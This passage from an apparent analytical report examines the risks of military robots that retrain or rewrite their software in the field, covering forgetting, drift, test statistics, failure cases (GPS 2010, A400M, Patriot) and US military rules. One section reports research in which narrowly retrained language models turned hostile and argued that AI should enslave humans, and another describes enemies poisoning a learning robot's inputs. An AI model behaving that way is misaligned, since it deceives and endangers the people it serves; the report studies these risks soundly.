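These patching tools are already useful to a programmer who reads each patch before accepting it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in follow-up work ending in March 2026, the AI Cyber Challenge finalists found 83 flaws in widely used software while working with its maintainers. A robot out of contact has no programmer to check its patches. It also lacks the computing power available to the finalists, who each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits.

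### How a model learns in the field

In-field learning leaves the code alone. After each example, training moves the model's weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

The gradient measures how quickly the error rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The step size determines how far they move.

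Suppose the example robot uses a toy model with a single weight. It scores ground by multiplying its brightness by a weight of 0.9, because pale ground used to mean dry road, and drives wherever the score exceeds 0.5. A snow-filled ditch with a brightness of 0.8 scores 0.72, so the robot drives into it. The correct score was 0. If the error is half the squared difference between the two scores, the gradient is 0.72 × 0.8, or 0.576. With a step size of 0.5, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.612. The ditch now scores 0.49, so the robot will avoid it next time.

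A pale concrete road with the same brightness now also scores 0.49, so the robot won't use it. Learning something new has damaged an older skill, because both depend on the same weight. This is called forgetting. Real models have millions of weights and can keep more skills separate, but their skills also share weights, and the damage can be severe enough that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

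One remedy is to store old examples and mix them with the new ones. This fails in the toy model because the road pulls the score towards 1 and the ditch pulls it towards 0, so both end up at 0.5. The model would need another input, such as the shadow along the edge of the ditch. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, is another remedy. It estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. This protects old skills but makes new ones somewhat harder to learn.

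### Where the training signal comes from

The toy model had to be given the correct score, which was 0. A person supplies such labels in a laboratory, but a robot in the field has to get them from somewhere else.

A robot's own body is the best source of labels for retraining its vision software. If the wheels slip or the chassis tilts, the software can use that to label the picture the camera took a few seconds earlier. A second sensor can also provide labels. Stanley, the Stanford car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, used lasers to find flat ground nearby, and its camera software continually learned what that ground looked like so that it could recognise more of it further ahead. People did not have to label the pictures, and the laser readings provided an independent check on what the software learned.

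Without a second source, a model can train on its own most confident answers as if they were correct. This often works when the change is mild, such as a slightly darker image, but when the model is confident and wrong, each round of training reinforces the error. The memory-based robot system from Singh and colleagues, described earlier, uses a third kind of signal, whether an action succeeded, so it needs a reliable way to recognise success.

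These signals are much better for driving than for targeting. A robot that drives into a ditch can detect the mistake within seconds, but one that mistakes a farm trailer for a military truck gets no such feedback, and if it fires, the wreckage won't show it what the target was. Its target recogniser would have to learn mainly from its own guesses, which are the weakest signal, even though targeting errors do the most harm.

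Small errors can also accumulate, slowly moving a model away from the version that people tested. Engineers call this drift, a word they also use for changes in the world, such as the arrival of snow. Suppose the robot retrains every night and rejects any new version that is more than one percentage point worse than the previous one on stored test pictures. If each version is half a point worse, all of them pass, and after 40 nights the model has lost 20 points. Comparing each version with the original, with the same limit, would catch this by the third night, but only for the kinds of scene in the stored pictures.

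### What DARPA's learning programme achieved

DARPA started its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2017 to develop systems that keep learning during use without losing what they already know. In one of the programme's early results, Marjaninejad and colleagues (2019) at the University of Southern California built a small robotic leg driven by tendons. After moving at random for five minutes, the leg learned to turn a treadmill without being given a model of its own mechanics.

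Most of the later work took place in simulation, including driving, drone flight and the strategy game StarCraft II. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A domain-agnostic approach for characterization of lifelong learning systems*, set out common measures for the programme, such as how well a system keeps an old skill while it learns a new one and whether one skill helps with another. They applied these measures to five systems and found trade-offs, including the familiar one between retaining old knowledge and learning new things. The programme made forgetting measurable and produced methods that reduce it, but it did not show that a robot can learn for months in an uncontrolled place and remain dependable, which a military user would need to know.

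### When an enemy supplies the examples

In war, an enemy plants some of what a robot sees, which the discussion so far has not taken into account. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal article on opaque AI in weapons, notes that opponents may try to game a system by manipulating what it perceives.

A decoy affects a frozen model only while it is in view, but it can have a lasting effect on a model that learns in the field, because the update rule treats staged scenes exactly like real ones. An enemy who controls enough of what the robot encounters can thus influence how it behaves later and elsewhere without breaking into its computer. Encryption and passwords do not prevent this, since the false information arrives through the camera. An odd result does not prove tampering, because the first snow of the winter and a deliberate deception both give the robot a run of examples that contradict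 its training.

The example robot uses the same camera software to steer and to target, so anyone who can influence what it learns about terrain may also influence what it learns about targets.

Program repair has a similar problem. ClearView pooled reports from many computers, and Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that malicious machines could send it false information and provoke a harmful patch. Their attack exercise did not include such machines. They suggest reproducing each error and testing each patch on trusted machines before distributing it. Similarly, a learning robot could hold back new examples until someone has checked them against another source. A smaller step size also limits how much any one scene can change what the robot has learned, but it slows learning about the snow too.

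### Side effects of narrow retraining

Forgetting damages skills that resemble the new one, but in some experiments on language models, retraining has also changed behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in 2025. They published a fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026, as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without saying it was insecure. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate after retraining was about 50%.

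In one control experiment, the user explained that the insecure code was for a security class, and training on the same code did not produce the hostile answers. Without that explanation, the model had apparently learned to act like the kind of assistant that slips bad code to an unsuspecting user, and it behaved that way in other conversations too.

Terrain classifiers and software that steers by adjusting motor commands have not learned about malicious characters from text, so there is little reason to expect that retraining on a week of snow data would make them malicious. For these systems, the *Nature* experiments support only the weaker conclusion that retraining can have effects beyond the task in the training data, and forgetting is more direct evidence of that. Malicious behavior is harder to rule out in robots whose control software is built on a language model, because they inherit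 what the model learned from human writing, but the *Nature* experiments did not test such robots. The effects of small changes can also stay contained, as they did when one robot model's word table was edited. Testers can't tell whether the effects of retraining are contained by checking only the task it was meant to improve.

### Military systems in service

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a fielded military robot or weapon that retrains its own model or rewrites its own code without human approval. The nearest confirmed examples are experimental, such as the neural network that learned in flight on NASA's F-15. Armed forces do retrain models on field data, but people usually test and approve the new version before it enters service.

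Armed forces rarely publish how their software adapts, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none exists. Electronic warfare is a likely place to find one. In 2012 DARPA began the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, which aimed to let aircraft work out responses to unfamiliar radar signals during a flight, when there may be no time to ask anyone. There is no public information on whether any aircraft now in service does this by learning or only by choosing among responses that people prepared.

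## Why a change weakens the evidence from earlier tests

A robot that has learned to drive on three wheels, or retrained its camera software on snow, is no longer quite the machine that testers examined. The more testing its approval relied on, the more this matters. Approval relies on a great deal of testing when the possible failures are rare but deadly, and a single change can put most of the results in doubt.

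### How many trials it takes

Suppose an armed robot fires at something it should not in a fraction p of its engagements. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim that p is below some limit need so many clean trials that a robot exactly at the limit would rarely have produced them. If "rarely" means a probability of α, the number is:

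n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The claim then has a confidence of 1 − α. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), testers need 2,995 trials without a failure to show that the rate of unintended engagements is no more than one in 1,000. If they planned to allow one failure, they would need about 4,700 trials.

| Claimed limit on failures | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Weeks at 50 trials a week |
|---|---|---|
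| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 600 |

Suppose a unit can run 50 realistic trials a week and the robot's software changes every week. If the old trials no longer count, 50 trials without an error can only show that the error rate is below about 5.8%, or one wrong engagement in 17. The robot may be much safer than that, but the people who approve it can't tell. A robot that errs once in 50 engagements has a 36% chance of passing all 50 trials, so the trials can't reliably distinguish it from one that errs once in 10,000.

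The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and both assumptions are easy to violate. Fifty runs past the same parked trailer on one afternoon are closer to one trial repeated 50 times than to 50 independent trials. Trials in July are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in January. Simulation can supply thousands of runs cheaply, but a simulator may leave out whatever causes the failure. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on physical hardware exposed its limits. An enemy adds to the problem by looking for situations that the testers left out.

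Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result for software that runs continuously. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To show in this way that a system will probably last a billion hours, testers would have to run it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The billion-hour figure comes from civil aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They note that military requirements are often lower, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against the system's own faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard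 IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why a fix is not pure gain

Even a bug fix weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it can introduce a new fault while removing an old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much damage a bad fix can do. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

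Fixes also bring less and less benefit. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers remove them first and the rare ones remain. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one of those faults barely improves reliability, and the new code may contain a worse fault. Some systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

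This is a reason not to let a robot patch every oddity it notices. A fault that has stopped the robot three times in a day is worth fixing even at some risk, but one that has appeared once in a year of service probably isn't, unless it is dangerous.

### When old tests still count

Engineers don't normally repeat every test after every change because that would take too much time. They start with change impact analysis, listing every routine that uses the changed code, every routine that reads data it produces, and everything that shares memory or processor time with it. They still rely on the earlier evidence for anything not on the list. In selective regression testing, they then rerun only the tests that exercise something on the list.

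Suppose programmers give the example robot a new routine for compressing its log files. If the routine runs on a separate computer that can't send anything to the others, the list is very short. If it shares a processor with the emergency stop, a slow compression job could delay the stop, so the stopping tests belong on the list even though the programmers didn't change the stopping code.

Designers can keep such lists short by putting separate functions on separate hardware, protecting each program's memory from the others, and making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend. They also noticed an opposite trend, towards running all of an aircraft's software on a few large computers. The example robot's shared camera software has the same weakness.

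Engineers can rely on earlier tests only as far as they can trust their analysis of what a change affected. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that engineers should treat their confidence in a safety claim formally, because they can rarely be certain of one. Suppose a robot's true rate of wrong engagements was one in 1,000, and its engineers are 99% sure that an update did not affect targeting. If they assume that every engagement goes wrong in the remaining 1% of cases, the overall chance of a wrong engagement is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the old rate, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the analysis. The assumption is too pessimistic, since a robot that always chose wrongly would fail its first trial. For the same reason, it is worth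 running a few dozen trials even after a change that supposedly affects nothing. They can't prove that failures are rare, but they quickly rule out the worst mistakes.

Another way to reuse evidence is the Bayesian approach, which Littlewood and Strigini prefer. It treats earlier operation as the basis for a starting belief, which new results then strengthen or weaken. But it is hard to decide how much the old version's record should count. Say a robot ran for 1,000 hours without failure before an update and 100 hours after it. Their formula gives a 92% chance that the next 100 hours will also be free of failures if the old record counts in full, and a 50% chance if it doesn't count at all. How much it should count depends on how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure the similarity of software.

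An armed force might instead trust the process that produces the changes. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successful retrainings, there is still about one chance in 22 that the next will fail. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new case resembles the earlier ones. That assumption may not hold for a robot, which usually retrains because something around it has changed.

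### Why learned models are harder

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* observes that software built from explicit rules is often easier to verify than software that has learned from data, though learned software usually scales better to large problems. The difference matters for retesting because change impact analysis, which identifies what an update might affect, needs boundaries between parts of the software. In ordinary code, an engineer can often show that one routine never affects another. In a neural network, nearly every output depends on a large share of the weights, so the analysis tends to list everything the network does. In the previous section's one-weight model, for example, learning to avoid a snowy ditch also made the model rule out a concrete road.

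An update can leave other behavior unchanged, as the edit to one robot's word table did. But the researchers knew this only because they ran all 430 of the other instructions. Even then, if those 430 were a representative sample, the result shows only that the edit changed fewer than about 0.7% of outcomes, at 95% confidence.

Testers of learned models can run the old and new versions on the same recorded pictures and count how often the two disagree, without anyone having to label the pictures. If the versions agree on all 2,995 pictures drawn at random from the field, the new one probably makes at most one extra error per 1,000 pictures, and most of the evidence for the old recogniser carries over. This method suits an update that should change very little, such as a faster version of the same model. A model retrained for snow should disagree with the old one on some pictures, so a person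 has to look at each disagreement and decide which version was right.

Recorded tests also become weaker evidence when they are reused to choose among many candidates. Suppose repair software on the robot produces 20 candidate models, each with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and keeps any that passes a set of 2,995 cases without error. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Software that can generate hundreds of versions overnight will nearly always find one that passes, as may have happened with the accepted weight edit that then failed its confirming test. Testing the chosen version on cases that played no part in choosing it would solve this problem, but a robot alone in a field may not have such cases.

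Engineers have not solved this problem for military systems in general. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe a mismatch between military hardware, which armed forces buy on a timescale of decades, and AI models, which may need updating within hours. They want incremental certification, meaning approval of a change without re-examining the whole system, to be demonstrated between 2027 and 2029. Until that happens, a plan to retrain armed robots every night assumes an approval method that does not yet exist.

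### When every robot is different

Evidence builds up quickly across a fleet because missions by different robots can be counted together, but only while the robots stay identical. If 100 identical robots each complete 30 missions without a failure, the 3,000 missions are enough to support a limit of one failure in 1,000.

If each robot may have or lack any of ten optional changes, there are up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations. If every robot is equally likely to have or lack each change, about 91 of the 100 robots will have a unique configuration. In the worst case, one robot's missions provide no evidence about another, so each robot has only its own 30 missions, which support a limit of about 9.5%. The actual limit lies between this worst case and the case of identical robots, since some changes, such as one to the log files, make little difference. Its exact position depends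 on how the changes interact, so the engineers again need change impact analysis.

Testing can recover some of the loss. Six well-chosen configurations are enough to try every combination of any two of the ten changes, which would expose a clash between two changes but not necessarily one that involves three. In-field learning has no such shortcut, because 100 robots that each retrain overnight on what they have seen will have 100 different models, and nobody can list the differences in advance.

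Divergence also makes failures harder to trace. When one robot in a uniform fleet fails, its owners know that all the others are at risk, but in a mixed fleet they first have to find out which robots share the fault.

### GPS receivers in 2010

The US Air Force had this problem on 11 January 2010, when it installed new software in the ground system that controls the GPS satellites. Some military receivers could then no longer lock on to the satellites' signals. CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS* gives the number as 8,000 to 10,000, out of more than 800,000 in military use. According to the trade publication SpaceNews, the affected receivers had trouble authenticating a new message format, and weapon designers had built them into at least 86 systems.

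Nobody had changed the receivers. The Air Force had tested the new ground software with other types, but an Air Force spokesman admitted in Associated Press' *Air Force* (2010) that its testers had no samples of this one. The manufacturer, Trimble, had run its own tests to Air Force specifications and found nothing wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signaling Intent* recounts that General Robert Kehler, the head of Air Force Space Command, blamed the receivers and not the ground software. Whoever was right, the software and the receivers had each passed their own side's tests, and the fault appeared only when they were used together.

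An Air Force contract notice quoted by SpaceNews described finding the affected receivers as "a daunting task". Some users did not know whether they had one, because it was built into other equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported the same year that each service bought GPS equipment for its own weapons and that no single authority coordinated the purchases. This probably made it harder to keep a complete list.

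Accounts of the consequences conflict. According to the notice, the Army had suspended its GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells because a round "could fall on friendly troops or civilians". The Air Force later told reporters that the problem had not grounded any weapon already in service. The notice is more specific, but it was written to justify a contract without competition, which was a reason to stress the urgency.

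A test with one receiver of every model in service would very likely have caught the fault. Without an inventory, testers could have used the sample-size formula instead. About 1% of receivers were affected, so a random sample of 299 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. After the failure, the Air Force began to acquire a wider range of receivers and to develop longer tests. In the U.S. Air Force's *Officials complete GPS software upgrade ahead of schedule* (2010), an officer calls a ground-software release completed that December "transparent to GPS users worldwide".

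When a robot changes its own software, change impact analysis has to cover the other machines that depend on the robot as well as the robot itself. A new message format or a new way of reporting position may be harmless on board but still disable another machine that relies on those messages or reports, and the robot can't test for this alone.

### The A400M at Seville in 2015

In the GPS case, the Air Force had not tested its new software with the receivers that failed. By contrast, a failed installation led to the crash of an Airbus A400M military transport near Seville on 9 May 2015. Minutes into a test flight, three of the plane's four engines stopped responding properly. Four of the six people on board died.

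Hepher (2017), in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*, describes extracts that Reuters saw from the Spanish military investigators' confidential report. Airbus workers' first attempt to install the engine software failed and wiped data for three engines, and the later upload did not restore those files. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* identifies them as "torque calibration parameters", which are unique to each engine and which its computer needs to work.

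The pilots had no warning before take-off. After take-off, the three engines stuck at high power. Controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew reduced power. Investigators found that the engines then stayed at idle despite attempts to regain power, according to an Airbus statement in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus Confirms Engine Failure on Military Plane Crash in Spain* (2015).

An aircraft with four engines can normally survive the loss of one, and designers count on failures being independent. If each engine had a separate one-in-1,000 chance of losing its data, the chance of exactly three losing it on the same aircraft would be about four in a billion. But the engines had all gone through the same installation process, so their risks were not independent. A bad update can similarly disable a main system and its backup together, because it reaches both.

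Flying other A400Ms, however many times, would not have revealed the fault, because their engines had the data they needed. AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015) reports that Airbus had every delivered aircraft checked and found no similar fault. A check after installation would have caught it by reading back the contents of each engine's computer, comparing them with the approved configuration, and preventing the engine from starting if anything was missing. Such a check was practicable, because ten days after the crash Airbus told operators to check each engine's control unit before the next flight.

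The engine makers had warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency in October 2014 that installation errors could cause engine data to be lost, and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. According to Hepher, the investigators thought the response was insufficient and that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis. They also noted that the engine makers had worried about human error, whereas the fault was technical. Airbus and the engine makers disagreed about whose staff should have installed the software.

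A robot that installs updates in the field faces similar risks if its power or radio link fails partway through. Because there may be no technician nearby, it needs the read-back check more than the aircraft did, and it also needs a way to return to the previous version.

People wrote, approved and installed the changes in both these cases, so human authorship doesn't guarantee that a change is safe. It would be unfair to demand that self-modifying robots achieve a perfection that Airbus and the US Air Force could not. But in these cases people could find out what had changed. The Air Force identified the cause and began devising a fix in less than two weeks, partly because it knew exactly what it had installed and when. If a robot had rewritten itself several times since its last contact, investigators would need an equally good record, which only the robot could have kept.

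### The Patriot at Dhahran in 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 others. A Patriot air defence battery was supposed to protect the area, but it did not fire. The official account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

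The Army designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying in Europe at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place for days and faced Scuds flying at five times the speed of sound. To track a Scud, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would next appear on radar and then examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time between two radar readings.

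The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the value stored in the 24-bit registers was too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, the converted time was 0.34 seconds behind. GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, so the radar was searching in the wrong place.

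In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel points out a gap in this explanation. The program needed only the difference between two times, so if both were slow by the same 0.34 seconds, the error would cancel. Skeel learned that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, and the full error remained. Skeel doesn't name his source, and GAO doesn't mention the routine. But his account is persuasive, because the rounding error alone would have made the elapsed time wrong by only one part in a million.

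On this account, an incomplete improvement made a harmless flaw deadly. A basic impact analysis, listing every place where the program converts clock time, would have revealed the problem, as would a test with the clock at 100 hours. The short runs for which the Army had designed the system would not have revealed it, because the gate moves only seven metres in the first hour. GAO reports that the Army has since run an endurance test.

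On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, and the Patriot loses its target at 50%, so it would do so after about 20 hours. Army officials did not do this simple calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, nine days before the attack, but arranging wartime transport took time, and the software reached Dhahran the day after the attack, on 26 February.

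Regular restarts could have prevented the problem without new software, since each one took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not tell them how long that was. The same message could have included an instruction to restart every eight hours, which would have kept the shift to about 20%, well below the 50% at which the Patriot loses its target.

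Caution about changes also kept the US Army from gathering its own evidence of the fault. The Israeli data came from recorders plugged into the Patriots. US commanders had such recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. That was a reasonable worry about adding equipment to a system in combat.

A timely fix might not have saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main documents did not support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70% of Scuds, and Skeel also mentions serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But the battery never fired, so it had no chance of stopping the missile, and a correction that would have given it a chance had existed for nine days before the attack.

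How much testing a correction needs therefore depends on what the system does without it. By GAO's figures, a Patriot that had run for more than about 20 hours would fail to track any Scud. Even a fix that had passed only 50 trials without a failure, and so might still fail up to 5.8% of the time, would have been much better than waiting for 2,995 trials. If the example robot's camera software starts to mistake farm trailers for military trucks, however, the robot can stop firing until someone has tested a new version. The battery at Dhahran did not have that option, because holding its fire would not have protected anyone.

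## What military rules require when a fielded system changes

The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the attack, and the 2010 GPS update went out before anyone had tried it on the receivers it disabled. Rules for changing military software have to prevent both late fixes and untested ones, which is hard because guarding against one makes the other more likely. US rules now include engineering standards for programmers, a directive on autonomous weapons, an instruction on code written by AI, and a memo telling officials not to delay counter-drone weapons. These rules seem to be meant for human programmers, but several also apply to a robot that changes itself.

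### How much checking a function needs

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon amended it in 2023. Two facts decide how thoroughly engineers must check a piece of software: how bad the worst accident could be, and how much control the software has over hardware. The highest severity class, catastrophic, includes any accident that could kill. For that class the standard requires the following work:

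| Software's control over hardware | On the example robot | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, and nothing can step in in time | Software aims and fires the gun | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| Acts alone, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | Software steers, and a separate emergency stop can halt the robot | The same |
| Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | Software aims, and the operator and a separate interlock must both release the gun | The same, without the code analysis |
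| Only informs the operator's decisions | Software marks possible targets on a screen | Analyse requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| Has no effect on safety | Software compresses log files | None |

The requirements are lighter when the worst possible accident is less severe. If that accident would make someone miss a few days of work, even software that acts on its own needs no analysis of its design or code.

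A program can move between rows of the table without changing. A target recogniser that marks trucks on a screen only informs the operator. If a later update connects the unchanged recogniser to the trigger, it belongs at the top of the table. An engineer who looked only at the changed lines of code would miss this.

The standard fits learned models less well. It adds code analysis for the most dangerous functions, but a neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and an engineer could read all of it without learning whether the network mistakes trailers for trucks. This analysis is the standard's most demanding step, and it is least useful for learned functions, which are the ones a robot is most likely to retrain.

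A programme that skips some of the work may still be allowed to field the system, but the standard treats the remaining risk as higher, and a more senior official has to accept it. After fielding, the programme office must keep looking for new hazards and review proposed engineering changes for their effect on safety. When a robot retrains itself overnight, no one submits a proposal that would trigger this review.

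### Patches and protected code

The *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), a guide for all the US services, lists generic safety requirements. Programmers are to change the source code and recompile it rather than patch the program directly. When they change a safety-critical function on a fielded system, they are to issue a complete replacement for the affected module. NATO's AOP-52, a guide to safe software in munitions, covers many of the same topics.

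ClearView altered running programs without their source code, contrary to the handbook's instructions to programmers. A robot that wrote a new steering routine and compiled it properly would satisfy the rule about patches, even if no person had read the routine. Retraining changes only the weights, not the source code, so it falls outside a rule based on the assumption that behaviour comes from code.

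DO-178C (2011), the standard that regulators use for aircraft software, takes a more useful approach by allowing some parts of a system to be "user-modifiable". An airline may change such a part, for example an electronic checklist, without asking the regulator or the manufacturer each time, as long as the change stays within limits set during the original certification. The designers must protect the rest of the software so that it remains safe whether or not the user makes the change correctly. Any software that provides this protection must meet the same standard as the function it protects. The designers must also show that the approved method is the only way to make a change.

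On the example robot, this arrangement would let the route planner change freely, provided the emergency stop worked however bad the new planner was. Because the boundary is approved in advance, nobody has to predict every change inside it. The arrangement would not help with the shared camera software, because the same program serves steering and targeting with no barrier between them. It also relies on the user being an airline with its own procedures and staff, which a robot that edits itself does not have.

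DO-178C also calls for a check that detects partial or corrupted installations. The A400M at Seville needed such a check, covering the engine data as well as the program.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main US policy on armed robots is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator help, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find, track and rank targets. The example robot is semi-autonomous as long as a person chooses each target.

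Both types must meet the directive's testing rules, regardless of how the military bought them. The rules also apply to a robot labelled a prototype once a unit uses it in operations.

Before a weapon is fielded, testers try it under realistic conditions in initial operational testing. Any later change must undergo "appropriate" verification and validation (V&V) and testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should automate this work where feasible and look for new operating states. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, directs the work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half.

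The Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A state transition matrix describes which states can lead to which others. A simple one for the example robot might look like this:

| From | To drive | To track a target | To fire | To stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track a target | Yes | – | After the operator confirms | Yes |
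| Fire | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Stop | After the operator restarts it | No | No | – |

Suppose the robot loses a motor and works out how to drive on three wheels. If testers never tried this, it is a fifth operating state, and the directive calls for tests tailored to it. It also adds eight possible transitions to the matrix, four into the new state and four out of it. One is from driving on three wheels to tracking a target, and testers might want to check whether the gun still points where the software aims it when one wheel has no drive.

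Changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. New code that let the robot go from tracking to firing without confirmation would change only one cell, but it would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, so the directive is right to treat such a change as more serious than most.

Retraining the recogniser on pictures of snow seems to change nothing in the table. The robot drives, tracks, fires and stops as before, though it may now track a farm trailer. The definition of an operating state, read literally, could still cover retraining, since a model's weights are a vector. Every night's training would then create a new state that needs its own tests. Engineers don't usually draw such diagrams that way. The general duty to test any further change applies on either reading, so the definition affects only how much testing a retrained model gets.

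The purpose of the testing is the vaguest part, because the directive does not define "critical safety features". An emergency stop is obviously one. The accuracy of a target recogniser ought to count too, because an error can kill, but an official who wanted a quick approval could argue that accuracy is a performance issue.

The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the system's design or surroundings that call for more tests. This goes further than most rules about software, since the first snow of the winter may be a reason to test the robot again even if its software has not changed.

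### When senior officials must review a weapon again

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The Department exempts several types of weapons, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming threats such as missiles and drones.

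An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from those already approved, putting it outside the scope of the earlier review. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the service that owns it asks.

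The comparison is at least with the right baseline, the weapon that officials approved rather than the previous night's version. The gradual drift described earlier can therefore add up to a substantial difference, provided that someone measures it.

Timing is the harder problem for a robot that changes itself, because the robot is already in operational use when it makes the change and nobody can review the new version before fielding. An autonomous weapon can therefore comply only if each change stays within the scope of its existing approval. Officials might try to define that scope broadly enough to include a range of future models. The directive neither provides for this nor rules it out.

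If a military need is urgent, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the reviews before development and fielding but not the separate section on testing, so an urgent need doesn't by itself excuse a service from testing a change.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms. Suppose the military fields the example robot in two versions, one with a gun and one with a stretcher, and both rewrite their braking software. Only the armed version has to meet the directive's testing rules, although a wounded soldier on the stretcher is just as exposed to brake failure. MIL-STD-882E still applies to the unarmed robot, but it has no equivalent of the directive's rules on new operating states.

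### Quick reprogramming and careful testing

Two provisions in the directive require that weapons can be reprogrammed quickly. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which sounds very much like retraining. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that people can promptly correct an autonomous weapon's unintended behaviour by reprogramming it. Any resulting change then needs appropriate testing.

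These requirements are compatible, because a service can prepare a change quickly and test it afterwards, but they allow very different timetables. A unit might retrain a recogniser in one night, but by the previous section's figures, testing the new version to a limit of one wrong engagement in 1,000 could take more than a year. The directive sets no deadline for the reprogramming and no level of confidence for the tests, so both depend on how "appropriate" is interpreted in each case.

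Some flexibility is reasonable. The directive says that making failures less likely does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", and the Patriot's failure to engage at Dhahran shows why. But the directive's wording could justify 50 trials or 3,000, and a commander who needs the robot tomorrow would obviously prefer 50.

Directive 3000.09 neither mentions nor forbids self-modification or in-field learning. It does not specify whether people or software should do the rapid reprogramming. Its testing rules would cover a change the robot made to itself because they apply to every change, regardless of who or what made it. An armed robot therefore could not use a retrained recogniser until someone had tested it, unless a service persuaded the testing office that the robot's own checks were appropriate.

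### Whether the 2023 text is still in force

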